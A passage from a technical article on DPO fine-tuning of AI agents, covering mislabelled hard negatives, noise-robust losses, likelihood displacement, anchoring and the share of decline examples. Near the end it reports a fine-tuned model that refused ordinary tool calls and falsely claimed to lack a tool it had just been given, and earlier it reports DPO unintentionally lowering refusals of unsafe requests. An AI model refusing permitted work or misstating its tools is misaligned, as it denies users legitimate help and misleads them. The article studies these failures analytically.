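The best-fitting gap $\Delta^*$ is 3.9 when 2% of pairs are reversed, 2.2 when 10% are and 0.85 when 30% are. At this gap, the gradients from the reversed pairs cancel those from the correct ones. In practice, most pairs occur only once in the data, and a large network can fit each of them separately. The loss on a single pair keeps falling as its gap widens, so DPO can go well past $\Delta^*$ and learn the reversed pairs as thoroughly as the correct ones.

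A mislabelled negative from mining usually makes the pair a tie rather than a reversal, because both answers are right and the ideal gap between them is zero. If the preferred label is assigned at random, a tie has the same average effect as a pair with a 50% chance of being reversed. The 33% of negatives that are mislabelled when mining from a pool of 20 would then be equivalent to about 17% reversed pairs.

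But correct answers may not be rejected at random. If half of the people who recorded demonstrations clicked the sponsored iPhone 16 and half clicked the one in the main list, the pairs rejecting each button cancel out. If people habitually skip sponsored listings, every pair rejects the sponsored button, and the agent learns to avoid a valid target. A loss that corrects for random errors does not prevent this.

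*ROPO* (2024), which proposes a training method for noisy data, cites studies that found error rates of 20% to 40% in preference data from both human and machine annotators. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a range of 5% to 20% for most real annotation. Neither range describes mined negatives, whose error rate depends on the pool size and the selection rule.

### Label smoothing and the noise-corrected loss

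If the developer can estimate $\varepsilon$, two simple changes to the loss take it into account. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, compare them. Write $\mathcal{L}(w,l)$ for the DPO loss on a pair as labelled and $\mathcal{L}(l,w)$ for the loss with the two answers swapped. Label smoothing, which Mitchell applied to DPO in 2023, mixes them:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{smooth}} = (1-\varepsilon)\,\mathcal{L}(w,l) + \varepsilon\,\mathcal{L}(l,w)$$

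The method is also called conservative DPO, but the name has nothing to do with declining to answer. Chowdhury and colleagues subtract the swapped loss instead:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{robust}} = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\mathcal{L}(w,l) - \varepsilon\,\mathcal{L}(l,w)}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

If each label is reversed at random with probability $\varepsilon$, the average of this second loss equals the DPO loss on the correct labels. With probability $1-\varepsilon$ a pair contributes the expression above, and with probability $\varepsilon$ it contributes the same expression with the two answers swapped. In the average, the terms for the reversed label cancel, leaving the DPO loss on the correct label multiplied by $(1-\varepsilon)^2-\varepsilon^2$, which equals the denominator.

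In DPO's gradient, each pair has the weight $\sigma(-\Delta)$. Smoothing subtracts $\varepsilon$ from this weight, and the noise-corrected loss adds $\varepsilon/(1-2\varepsilon)$. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the weights are:

| Reward gap | DPO | Label smoothing | Noise-corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.63 |
| 2.2 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.23 |
| 5 | 0.007 | −0.093 | 0.13 |

With smoothing, training widens the gap only up to 2.2 and narrows it if it goes further, so no single pair can dominate. This does little to protect a mislabelled answer when $\beta$ is low. A gap of 2.2 corresponds to a change in the probability ratio by a factor of nine at $\beta = 1$, but by a factor of about 3.5 billion at $\beta = 0.1$, which is enough to eliminate the sponsored listing from the agent's behaviour.

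The noise-corrected loss does the opposite. It pushes harder on every pair, including the mislabelled ones, and relies on the correct majority to outweigh them. The weight on a pair never fades to zero, and the loss on a single pair has no lower limit, so a network that can memorise individual pairs can keep reducing the loss by widening the gap. The correction also makes training noisier. Chowdhury and colleagues calculate that it needs about $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ times as many pairs as DPO would need with correct labels, or 1.6 times as many at a 10% error rate and 25 times at 40%.

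The researchers tested both losses by training GPT-2 Large, a small language model, to write positive film reviews from preference data with 40% of the labels reversed. The noise-corrected loss achieved an average reward of 0.99, the same as DPO with clean labels. With the reversed labels, DPO averaged 0.88 and the smoothed loss averaged 0.83. But before reversing any labels, the researchers had removed pairs whose rewards differed by 0.1 or less. The test therefore left out the closest pairs, which hard-negative mining is designed to find.

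### Estimating the reliability of each pair

Both losses apply the same $\varepsilon$ to every pair, although a sponsored copy of the right phone is much more likely to be mislabelled than a privacy link. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) estimates a separate probability of reversal for each pair. At a probability of 0.5, the pair has no influence on training, which is right for a tie, and above 0.5 the training direction reverses.

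Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, give each pair a reliability weight between 0 and 1. A weight of 1 gives ordinary DPO, 0.5 removes the pair's influence, and 0 fully reverses the preference. Their method trains the policy with DPO, then compares the policy's reward gaps with the labels. It keeps a pair's weight at 1 if the two agree or disagree only mildly, lowers it if they disagree strongly, and continues training with the new weights.

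The experiment used a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on about 20,000 UltraFeedback comparisons, with up to 30% of the labels reversed at random. Smoothing and the noise-corrected loss both used the true error rate, which a developer would normally have to guess. The table gives win rates against models trained with DPO on the unaltered labels, so 50% means equally good. A reward model judged the responses, and the figures are averages over three training runs.

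| Labels reversed | DPO | Label smoothing | Noise-corrected | Reliability weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50.0% | – | – | 52.8% |
| 10% | 45.9% | 43.9% | 49.4% | 53.4% |
| 20% | 41.7% | 36.6% | 46.6% | 53.7% |
| 30% | 34.5% | 29.9% | 40.0% | 55.1% |

DPO lost between 4 and 7 points for each additional 10% of reversed labels. That loss is serious, but smaller than an estimate cited in *ROPO* that 10% more noise may reduce the win rate by 30%. Smoothing did worse than no correction, as in the film-review test. One likely reason is that reversed labels already reduce the gap, and smoothing reduces it further. With 30% of labels reversed, the best-fitting common gap falls from 0.85 under DPO to 0.32 under smoothing.

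The reliability weights did best of these four methods, but probably not just because they identified the reversed labels. They also improved on DPO when nobody had reversed any labels. PLC-DPO, a rival method, had an average win rate of 54.0%, against 54.1% for the reliability weights, even though it spread its corrections evenly over correct and reversed pairs. Luo and colleagues found that their own method lowered the weight of only 30% to 31% of the reversed pairs, along with 11% to 13% of the correct ones.

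Hard negatives are a particularly difficult case for such methods. Luo and colleagues prove that, with one label per pair and equal odds of reversal, even a method that knows the true reward gap $d$ will misjudge whether the label was reversed with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{|d|}}$$

The chance that a label is reversed is under 1% when the true gap between the two answers is 5, but 27% at a gap of 1 and 50% at a gap of 0. Two near-identical buttons have a true gap close to 0, so it is almost impossible to tell from the label whether it is right. In simulations that reversed only clear-cut pairs, with gaps of at least 3.5, the method found 95% of the reversed pairs and wrongly flagged 0.8% of the others. Discarding flagged pairs can also remove useful ones, because a strong disagreement between policy and label can mean either that the label is wrong or that the policy is making the mistake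 the pair should correct.

### Checking negatives before training

A developer can also check the candidates themselves for information that the labels don't contain. The easiest check discards answers equivalent to the preferred one, as Agentic-DPO does. For the shopping agent, a program could compare the product number and price behind each "Buy" button and remove the sponsored iPhone 16. This takes almost no effort and rarely discards a real mistake, but it only finds the kinds of equivalence the developer thought of.

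Another rule that takes little compute is to skip the highest-ranked candidates. *Boosting Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning with False Negative Cancellation* (Huynh, Kornblith and colleagues, 2020) tested a version of this on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Each photograph had 8,190 negatives, of which about eight would belong to its own class if the classes were equally common. Dropping the two most similar negatives changed accuracy by as much as 1 percentage point. The best version dropped eight and raised accuracy from 66.4% to 67.4%.

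Huynh and colleagues also tried treating the suspects as extra right answers. This raised accuracy to 68.2%, but only when they identified the suspects carefully, by comparing each one with several crops of the original photograph. With a cruder comparison, accuracy was lower than with no correction at all. Dropping the suspects was much less sensitive to mistakes, since losing a few true negatives hardly matters when thousands remain. But a preference pair has only one rejected answer, so a developer who drops it must find a replacement or lose the pair.

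A score ceiling discards candidates that score too close to the known right answer, so the cutoff adapts to each case. *Boosting Data Utilization for Multilingual Dense Retrieval* (Huang, Mo and colleagues, 2025) compares several such rules against a check by a second model. The researchers trained BGE, a text retrieval model, on queries in 16 languages and scored its ranking of the first ten results from 0 to 100.

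| Choice of negatives | Average score |
|---|---|
| Top-ranked candidates, unfiltered | 67.6 |
| Skipping the first 10 | 67.8 |
| Ceiling at a fixed similarity of 0.6 | 67.8 |
| Ceiling 0.15 below the right passage | 67.9 |
| Ceiling at 90% of the right passage's score | 68.1 |
| Full method, with a language model as judge | 70.6 |

Huang and colleagues tuned each of the five simple rules for its best result, but none added more than half a point, and all left the model below the 69.2 it scored before this training. In the full method, they collected 40 candidates per query and had a large language model compare each with the query and the known right passage. The language model removed 19.5% of the candidates on average, from 9.4% in Bengali to 32.6% in English. If all the removed candidates were relevant, seven negatives drawn at random from the unfiltered candidates would include at least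 one relevant passage in 78% of cases.

The gain of 2.5 points over the best simple rule may not come entirely from the judge, because the full method also found extra negatives for queries with too few left and changed how it grouped the training examples. Better evidence that the judge mattered is that removing it alone reduced the score from 70.6 to 67.5. The score fell to 68.1 when the judge did not see the known right passage, so a developer who uses a judge should show it the preferred answer. Huang and colleagues also found that results usually peaked with 30 to 40 candidates per query. They suggest that fewer candidates offer too few good negatives, while more make it harder to identify the mislabelled negatives.

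Carrying out an action takes the most resources of any check and is usually the most reliable. In a copy of the shop, a program could click the sponsored button and check whether an iPhone 16 ends up in the basket. This method also recognises valid actions that look nothing like the recorded one. But the developer needs a website that can be reset and a program that recognises success. An early step is harder to judge, because the agent has to finish the task from there and may fail through a later mistake. When results vary by chance, the developer needs several runs, and Sourirajan and colleagues used a significance test for this reason.

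The developer can run fewer tests by checking candidates from hardest to easiest and stopping at the first wrong answer. If each of 50 candidates has a 2% chance of being an unmarked right answer, the pool contains one such answer on average. Even if the right answers always rank as the hardest, finding a wrong one takes about two tests on average.

### What filters discard by mistake

All the filters that use fewer resources risk removing the hard negatives the developer was looking for. In the earlier example, Triton's similarity measure gave the iPhone 16 Pro's button a score of 0.92. A ceiling at 90% of the right button's score of 1 would remove both the sponsored copy and the iPhone 16 Pro, leaving the agent without the comparison it most needs. On the page of flights with identical "Select" buttons, the same ceiling would remove every flight except the right one.

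At the detection rates of Luo and colleagues, a filter can discard more correct pairs than mislabelled ones. If 100 of 1,000 pairs are mislabelled, and the filter discards 31% of those and 11% of the correct pairs, it removes 31 errors and 99 correct pairs. The error rate falls only from 10% to about 8%. Luo and colleagues reduce the weight of suspect pairs instead of discarding them, so wrongly flagging a correct pair does less harm.

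The language model judge may not have avoided this problem. Huang and colleagues report that three people checked 100 passages in each of five languages, which they describe as a sample of the passages the judge had identified as mislabelled negatives. The people rated 87% to 94% of these passages irrelevant, which the researchers present as support for the judge. But if the sample is described accurately, most of the discarded passages were true negatives. If the sample actually came from the passages the judge kept, the result supports the filter. The higher retrieval score fits the second reading better, but it doesn't show which is right, because removing very hard negatives could help even when their labels are correct.

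A developer can avoid this ambiguity by having people judge separate samples of the discarded and retained answers. The share of discarded answers that are wrong shows how many genuine negatives the filter is losing, and the share of retained answers that are right shows how many labelling errors will still enter training.

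## How suppressing wrong answers can also suppress right ones

Training the policy against a wrong answer can also lower the probability of a right answer that resembles it, even when the labels are correct. A mislabelled negative does more direct harm because it trains the policy to avoid an acceptable answer.

The DPO loss allows this because it depends only on the reward gap between the two answers. Suppose the shopping agent gives the iPhone 16 a probability of 0.50, the iPhone 16 Pro 0.40, the privacy link 0.05 and "None" 0.05. The network computes a score called a logit for each answer, then exponentiates the logits and rescales the results to sum to one. The table shows the effects of different changes in the logits, with $\beta = 1$.

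| Change in logits | iPhone 16 | iPhone 16 Pro | Privacy link | "None" | DPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.69 |
| Pro −3 | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Pro −3, iPhone 16 −2 | 0.36 | 0.11 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.31 |
| Pro −5, iPhone 16 −2 | 0.40 | 0.02 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.05 |

In the third row, the loss has more than halved, although the agent now clicks the right button less often. The last row has the same loss as the second, but the agent clicks the right button half as often. An agent that always takes the most probable answer would still buy the iPhone 16 in every row, but "None" would become more probable than the right button if that button's logit fell by more than 2.3 while the logits of "None" and the link stayed the same.

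DPO's gradient raises the preferred logit and lowers the rejected one, so the right logit would not fall if training could adjust each logit separately. But the logits share parameters. Suppose each logit includes the item's price multiplied by a weight, and the price is 3 for the Pro, 2 for the iPhone 16, and 0 for the link and "None". Reducing that weight by 1 widens the gap between the two phones by 1 and produces the third row exactly, but it does so by teaching the agent to avoid expensive buttons. Training would also strengthen any feature that favours the iPhone 16, such as an exact match with the requested name, so the outcome depends on which differences between the two phones the network represents most strongly.

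Longer answers add another weakness. If the agent writes out its action, the two answers might be `click "Buy iPhone 16"` and `click "Buy iPhone 16 Pro"`. Each answer's log-probability is a sum over its tokens, so the terms for the shared opening cancel in the reward gap. The agent chooses between clicking and answering "None" at the first token, so this pair doesn't directly train it to keep clicking. Other updates could move probability from "click" to "None" without changing the pair's loss.

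### Likelihood displacement

In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) use the term likelihood displacement for cases where training reduces the loss but also lowers the average log-probability of the preferred answers. They call it benign if the lost probability goes to answers that are just as good, and catastrophic if it goes to much worse ones.

The first experiment reduced the problem to a single prompt with one-token answers, asking the model whether it agreed with a statement. After a round of imitation training, each model was trained with DPO on one randomly chosen prompt, and the results were averaged over ten such runs. The table shows the largest fall in the preferred answer's probability during training for some of the answer pairs.

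| Model | Preferred over rejected | Probability of preferred answer | Some answers that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.03 | Other spellings of "yes" |

The last case is harmless because "yes" in lower case means the same thing. In the others, the two answers had similar meanings, and some of the probability moved to answers with the opposite meaning.

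To explain this, Razin and colleagues analysed the vector $W_y$ that the model uses to score each token $y$. For a preferred token $w$ and a rejected token $l$, the preferred token's log-probability falls faster when this quantity is larger:

$$\langle W_w, W_l\rangle + \sum_{z \neq w,l} \pi_\theta(z \mid x)\,\langle W_z,\; W_w - W_l\rangle$$

The first term measures how well the two vectors align. The second shows which other tokens gain probability, which are those that align with the difference $W_w - W_l$. Subtracting one vector from a similar one removes most of what they share, which for "No" and "Never" probably includes the negation, so the remainder can point towards "Yes". In the price example, the difference between the phones points towards cheaper options, including "None", which costs nothing.

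For longer answers, they derived the centred hidden embedding similarity, or CHES, score. If $H_w$ is the sum of the network's internal vectors as it produces each token of the preferred answer, and $H_l$ is the same for the rejected one, then

$$\mathrm{CHES} = \langle H_w, H_l\rangle - \lVert H_w\rVert^2$$

Razin and colleagues ranked the preference pairs in UltraFeedback by a score that is higher when the network represents the two responses more similarly. They took groups of 512 pairs from five points in the ranking and trained on each group separately. The preferred responses lost more probability in higher-scoring groups and gained probability in the lowest-scoring ones.

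The edit distance between the two texts did not predict the losses, so token overlap is a poor sign that two answers will interfere with each other. Triton's mining score relies heavily on an edit distance between page elements, so it may not identify risky negatives either. The CHES score sums over tokens and therefore tends to be higher when the rejected response is longer, so length may explain some of its success.

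### An experiment that made models refuse less

Likelihood displacement can also make a policy less cautious. Razin and colleagues trained two chat models, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, to refuse unsafe requests. They sampled two responses per request from the model, had a judge model label each as a refusal or not, and preferred refusals. When both responses had the same label, a reward model chose between them. For more than 70% of the requests, both responses were refusals.

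After DPO, Gemma's refusal rate on the training requests dropped from 80.5% to 54.8%, and Llama's from 74.4% to 33.4%. The rates on separate test requests fell by similar amounts. The models complied with requests they had previously refused, although the researchers had trained them only to refuse.

Razin and colleagues also trained only on pairs in which neither response was a refusal, and refusal rates fell there too. This suggests that probability doesn't always move away from what the two answers have in common. If it did, pairs of refusals would make a model comply, and pairs of clicks would make a shopping agent decline. In the example, the privacy link gains as much as "None" does, so a developer who finds that the right click has become less probable cannot assume that the agent has become over-conservative.

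### The squeezing effect

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, studied what happens when a training step pushes one answer down. If the logits can move freely, a step of size $\eta$ against the rejected answer $l$ changes the logit $z_i$ of each answer $i$ by

$$\Delta z_i = \eta\,\big(\pi_i - \mathbf{1}[i = l]\big)$$

where $\pi_i$ is the answer's current probability and the last term is 1 for the rejected answer and 0 for the others. Every other logit rises in proportion to the probability its answer already has, so the likeliest answer gains most. Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect.

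With the starting probabilities above and $\eta = 1$, a step against the iPhone 16 Pro raises the iPhone 16 from 0.50 to 0.72 and lowers "None" from 0.05 to 0.046. A step against the privacy link raises the iPhone 16 only to 0.55, leaves the Pro at 0.40, and lowers "None" to 0.035. Pushing down an already unlikely answer therefore lowers other unlikely answers more than pushing down a likely one does, and it hardly affects the agent's main mistake, which is choosing the Pro. Squeezing helps the agent here because the right button is already the most likely answer. If the agent usually answered "None" on such pages, the same process would make it do so even more often.

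DPO also pushes the preferred answer up. When both answers are single tokens that follow the same text, the $\pi_i$ terms of the two pushes cancel and the squeeze disappears. It returns in longer answers because tokens after the first difference no longer follow the same text.

Ren and Sutherland measured the effect in language models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters. They trained each on 5,000 preference pairs and tracked its probabilities for several kinds of response, including paraphrases of the preferred and rejected answers. During DPO, the log-probabilities of all these responses fell. In one run, the total log-probability of the model's most likely token at each position of the preferred answer rose from −113 to −63, so the model was becoming more confident in what it already tended to produce. *Learning to Align Human Code Preferences* (2025) found a similar pattern in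 programming, where DPO lowered the model's confidence in both preferred and rejected code, while imitation steadily raised it for the preferred code.

Likelihood displacement is worse when the model's internal representations of the rejected and right answers are similar, while squeezing is worse when the policy already assigns the rejected answer a low probability. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studied models that process images and text, likewise attributes squeezing to easy negatives. A rule that selects the policy's most probable mistake, as Agentic-DPO does, should limit squeezing but does not protect against displacement. A rule that selects the wrong answer most similar to the right one may choose a negative that the policy would hardly ever produce, which risks both problems.

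### Negative updates over a whole training run

A calculation for one training step may not predict the result of thousands of steps. In *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) took a trained model's final responses and checked at earlier points in training whether each part of the update had moved the model towards them. On new prompts of the same kind as the DPO training data, the upward push on preferred answers accounted for most of the movement towards the final responses, while the downward push on rejected answers showed no clear tendency towards or away from them. On related prompts from another dataset, the downward push at first moved the model away from the final responses and later towards them. In two reinforcement-learning methods, PPO and GRPO, the downward push mostly offset the upward push.

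Suppressing wrong answers can improve a model even when no updates reinforce right ones. Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Dissecting Long Reasoning Models*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics with GRPO and discarded the updates from its correct solutions. Its accuracy on the AIME 2024 competition still rose from 28.8% to 35.0%, compared with 36.4% when it learned from both correct and wrong solutions and 34.0% when it learned from correct ones alone. On four tests outside the training domain, it averaged 46.1% after learning only from wrong solutions, slightly above the 44.9% it averaged after learning from both. A 7-billion-parameter model did equally well on those tests whether it learned from both or only from wrong solutions.

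The policy generated the wrong solutions itself, so they were less likely to be the improbable answers that cause the most squeezing. GRPO also limits the size of each update. The result therefore does not show that DPO on a fixed set of mined negatives is equally safe.

### Why an anchor helps

The simplest remedy is to add the imitation loss on the preferred answer to the DPO loss as an anchor, with a weight $\alpha$. For the shopping agent, this restores the pressure on the first token, "click", because imitation raises the probability of the whole action.

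Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking DPO*, show how the two terms combine. The upward push on the preferred answer has the weight

$$\beta\,\sigma(-\Delta) + \alpha$$

DPO's upward push fades as the reward gap widens, while the anchor stays constant and so becomes more dominant. With the common settings $\beta = 0.1$ and $\alpha = 1$, the anchor is already 20 times as strong at the start of training. Cho and colleagues warn that an anchor this strong can pull the policy far from the reference model and cause overfitting. When they trained a small model for 100 passes over 1% of UltraFeedback, the anchored version drove the probability of the preferred responses towards 100%.

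There is also a theoretical case for anchoring, summarised in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026). With an imitation term, the trained policy provably competes with any policy whose answers the data covers well, whereas plain DPO needs data that covers every policy it might learn. But this guarantee also requires the data to cover the base model's own answers well, which may not hold when other, larger models wrote the answers in the data.

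Agentic-DPO's accuracy fell from 90.9% to 72.5% without its anchor, and Ge, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Ada-RS*, report an even larger difference. They wanted to train an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model to call the right tools for an online shop, without writing out its reasoning on easy requests. For each request, they collected three responses with reasoning and three without. They scored each response by whether it called the right tool, minus a penalty for long reasoning that was larger on easy requests. They formed preference pairs, mostly from responses whose scores differed widely, and trained with DPO and an anchor of weight 1.

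| Training | Accuracy | Average output, tokens | Responses with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the anchor | 63.8% | 452 | 100% |
| With the anchor | 89.2% | 88 | 6.1% |

Without the anchor, the model continued to reason every time. Ge and colleagues do not report the probabilities of the preferred responses, so it is unclear whether these fell or rose too little. Either is possible because the loss constrains only the difference between preferred and rejected responses. The anchor alone may also have produced most of the effect, since imitating short, correct responses would teach the model to skip its reasoning. The table has no run that uses imitation alone on the same selected responses, which would test this.

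### DPO-Positive and Bounded-DPO

Two other losses protect the preferred answer by changing DPO's comparison. DPO-Positive, from Pal and colleagues, subtracts a penalty from the reward gap when the preferred answer falls below its starting probability:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPOP}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(\Delta - \lambda\max(0,\,-r_w)\big)\big]$$

Here $r_w$ is $\beta$ times the change in the preferred answer's log-probability from the reference model to the policy, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty.

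Bounded-DPO, which Cho and colleagues proposed, limits the benefit of suppressing the rejected answer. In the reward gap, it replaces the policy's probability for that answer with the mixture

$$\pi_{\text{mix}}(y_l\mid x) = \lambda\,\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x) + (1-\lambda)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)$$

Even if the policy's probability drops to zero, the mixture stays at or above $(1-\lambda)$ times the reference probability. Once the mixture is close to that limit, the policy can reduce the loss further only by raising the preferred answer's probability. Cho and colleagues prove that, when training on a single pair with a steadily falling loss, the preferred answer keeps at least $(1-\lambda)$ of its original probability. This guarantee is weak, because with their recommended $\lambda = 0.5$, the probability of the iPhone 16 could still fall from 0.50 to 0.25.

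The second and fourth rows of the first table show how the loss functions differ. DPO scores the two policies equally, although one clicks the right button twice as often.

| Loss at $\beta = 1$ | Right click at 0.81 | Right click at 0.40 |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Anchor term alone | 0.21 | 0.92 |
| DPO-Positive, $\lambda = 5$ | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Bounded-DPO, $\lambda = 0.5$ | 0.29 | 0.50 |

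Cho and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models with each loss and tested them on IFEval, which checks whether responses follow explicit instructions, and GSM8K, a set of school math problems.

| Loss | IFEval, 0.5B model | IFEval, 7B model | GSM8K, 0.5B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 25.25 | 72.73 | 27.45 |
| DPO with anchor | 25.95 | 73.53 | 26.91 |
| DPO-Positive | 26.46 | 72.46 | 29.04 |
| Bounded-DPO | 27.15 | 74.28 | 29.95 |

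Bounded-DPO scored highest in every column, but the researchers ran each configuration only once. IFEval has 541 prompts, so a single score has a standard error of about 2 points, as large as most of the differences between scores. Cho and colleagues also argue that DPO-Positive retains DPO's basic flaw. DPO-Positive let unlisted answers gain probability in their small artificial example, but in the language model it raised the probability of the preferred responses and stayed close to the reference model.

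### A larger beta and gated updates

A larger $\beta$ makes DPO's updates fade sooner, so they stop pushing down a rejected answer that the policy already almost never produces. Early in training, however, it strengthens the updates, because the gradient weight $\beta\,\sigma(-\Delta)$ starts to shrink with $\beta$ only once the gap $\Delta$ exceeds about 1.3. Even with a larger $\beta$, the loss doesn't distinguish between the two policies in the last comparison. Raising $\beta$ can limit displacement, but the right answer's probability may still fall before the updates fade, and in the S-DPO trials very high values kept the model from learning the ranking.

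Mouiche and Bahi (2026), in *Gradient-Gated DPO*, reduce the push only where the rejected response has become improbable. They multiply the rejected response's log ratio by

$$g = \sigma\big(50\,(s - 0.10)\big)$$

where $s$ is the geometric mean of its token probabilities. The factor is close to 1 for likely responses, 0.5 at $s = 0.10$, and below 0.01 as $s$ approaches zero.

They compared this method with others on a 410-million-parameter model and 5,000 pairs of dialogue responses. The table shows changes in log-probability since the imitation stage.

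| Method | Preferred responses | Unrelated responses | Preferred minus rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | −11.9 | −27.6 | +14.5 |
| Imitation of both answers, then DPO | −12.2 | −20.3 | +8.9 |
| IPO | −1.0 | −7.8 | +8.5 |
| Cal-DPO | +1.0 | −3.0 | +7.8 |
| Gate-DPO | +1.2 | −1.4 | +8.5 |

These are totals for whole responses. For a response of 100 tokens, a fall of 11.9 means that each token becomes about 11% less likely on average. DPO widened the reward gap most but also did the most damage to unrelated responses, so a developer who compared the methods only by reward gap would have picked the one that did the most damage. IPO and Cal-DPO, which aim for fixed targets instead of an ever wider gap, avoided most of the fall. IPO does not protect completely, because Razin and colleagues also found displacement with it in their single-token tests.

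The second row shows results for a remedy from Ren and Sutherland, who added the rejected responses to the imitation stage so that these responses would no longer be improbable when DPO began. In their own experiment, after four passes of DPO, responses from the resulting model won 69% of comparisons with the ordinary pipeline with ChatGPT as the judge, and 60% with Claude as the judge. Mouiche and Bahi found that this remedy reduced the damage to unrelated responses but did not benefit the preferred ones.

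The gate is designed to counter squeezing and may do little against displacement from a close lookalike. If the iPhone 16 Pro is a single token and the agent still gives it a probability of 0.40, $g$ is almost exactly 1 and the update is almost the same as in DPO.

### Filtering pairs that are too similar

To remove the similar pairs, Razin and colleagues ranked their refusal data by a length-adjusted CHES score and kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest scores. DPO on these pairs raised refusal rates. An anchor on the full data also prevented the drop in refusals, but filtering raised the rates more. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs worked about as well, but keeping more caused refusals to drop again.

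The filter also tended to remove pairs of two refusals, because they often had high scores, so a larger share of the remaining data directly compared refusing with complying. Some of the improvement may have come from those clearer comparisons, and some from training on far fewer pairs.

Such a filter, like a similarity ceiling, could discard the comparison between the iPhone 16 and the iPhone 16 Pro. An anchor keeps that pair in training and counteracts the fall in the right answer's probability, so it is the better first choice when the task depends on telling near-identical options apart. Filtering makes more sense when the difference between the similar answers hardly matters, such as which of two acceptable refusals is better worded.

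## How many examples should teach the model to decline

Even with correct labels, a policy can become over-conservative if too many training examples have "None", a refusal or "I don't know" as the right output. It learns to decline by default and keeps doing so in deployment, where valid targets are much more common than in training.

### The base-rate shift

In the part of Triton built on Mind2Web, 153,000 of the 300,000 examples, or 51%, have "None" as the right output. Suppose that only 5% of real requests have no valid target. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a given page and request $x$ have no target are

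$$\frac{P(\text{none}\mid x)}{P(\text{target}\mid x)} = \frac{P(\text{none})}{P(\text{target})}\times\frac{P(x\mid\text{none})}{P(x\mid\text{target})}$$

The first factor on the right is the odds before the agent looks at the page, and the second is the evidence from the page and the request. Adding decline examples changes the first factor, so training inflates the odds by

$$R = \frac{0.51/0.49}{0.05/0.95} \approx 19.8$$

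| True chance that there is no target | Chance according to the trained agent |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2% |
| 1% | 17% |
| 4.8% | 50% |
| 10% | 69% |
| 30% | 89% |

When the iPhone 16 is plainly on the page, the shift makes little difference. It matters more on harder pages, such as one where the shop lists the phone under a model number. There, an agent that always takes the most probable answer will decline once the true chance that the target is missing passes about 5%, and earlier if it splits the remaining probability among several buttons. If Triton's setting of 50 decline examples meant a share of 83%, $R$ would be 93.

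This calculation assumes that cases without a target look the same in training as in use. Edited instructions may not meet that condition, because an agent can learn to recognise the editing. The calculation also assumes that the agent's probabilities match the frequencies in its training data. Imitation on a large dataset brings them closer to those frequencies, but a short fine-tuning run leaves some of the agent's earlier behaviour in place.

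If the assumptions hold, the developer can correct the shift in any of these ways:

- Resample the data. With 147,000 examples that have a target, a 5% share means keeping about 7,700 decline examples.
- Keep all the examples but give each decline example 1/19.8 of the weight of the others in the loss.
- Leave training alone and subtract $\ln 19.8$, or about 3, from the logit of "None". In a choice between "None" and one button, the agent then declines only when its uncorrected probability for "None" exceeds 95%.

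Resampling throws away variety that reweighting keeps. Adjusting the logit needs no new training, but it works best for a fixed output such as "None" and less well for a chatbot, which can phrase a refusal in many ways.

The right share also depends on how much harm each kind of error does. If a wrong purchase does as much harm as $c$ needless declines, the agent should decline when the true odds of a missing target exceed $1/c$. An uncorrected agent with $R = 19.8$ behaves as if $c$ were about 20. A developer who thinks a wrong purchase is four times as bad as a needless decline could train on about 17% decline examples instead of 51%.

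### Tool calls when no tool fits

Tool-calling agents must also choose between acting and declining. The Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard (BFCL) tests this with "irrelevance" prompts, which offer only functions that do not fit the request, so the right response is to call none. Leading models were right on only 80.2% of these prompts on average, according to *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (2026).

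Kovalenko and Redchych (2026) give the most detailed comparison of decline data in *Small agents should know what their tools do*. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B by imitation on about 21,000 examples, some from public tool-use collections and some from a simulated office. About 16% of the examples opened without a tool call, and several hundred contained stock phrases about lacking access to tools. They then tried three other mixes. The first left out the stock refusals and most other public examples that opened without a call. The second started from the first and removed the needed tool from 10% of the office tasks, so that the model had to decline. The third replaced 1,500 public examples with near misses, in which the available tools were on the right topic but could not do the job.

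The table combines their counts for 2,111 BFCL prompts that needed a call and 1,124 irrelevance prompts.

| Training | No call, although a tool fits | Call, although no tool fits |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.6% | 17.6% |
| Original mix | 45.1% | 10.8% |
| Stock refusals filtered out | 1.5% | 25.6% |
| Filtered, with declines for a missing tool | 0.5% | 31.9% |
| Filtered, with near-miss declines | 0.9% | 19.9% |

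The base-rate shift does not explain the 45.1%. Irrelevance prompts make up 35% of this test, so a training share of 16% should have made the model call tools too often. Kovalenko and Redchych suggest that the model learned to refuse anything that looked like a request for a computation. On simple Python functions, it answered 374 of 400 prompts without a call, and in 255 of those cases it claimed to have no access to the tool it had just received. The problem did not show up on the office tasks, where the same model solved 99.4%.

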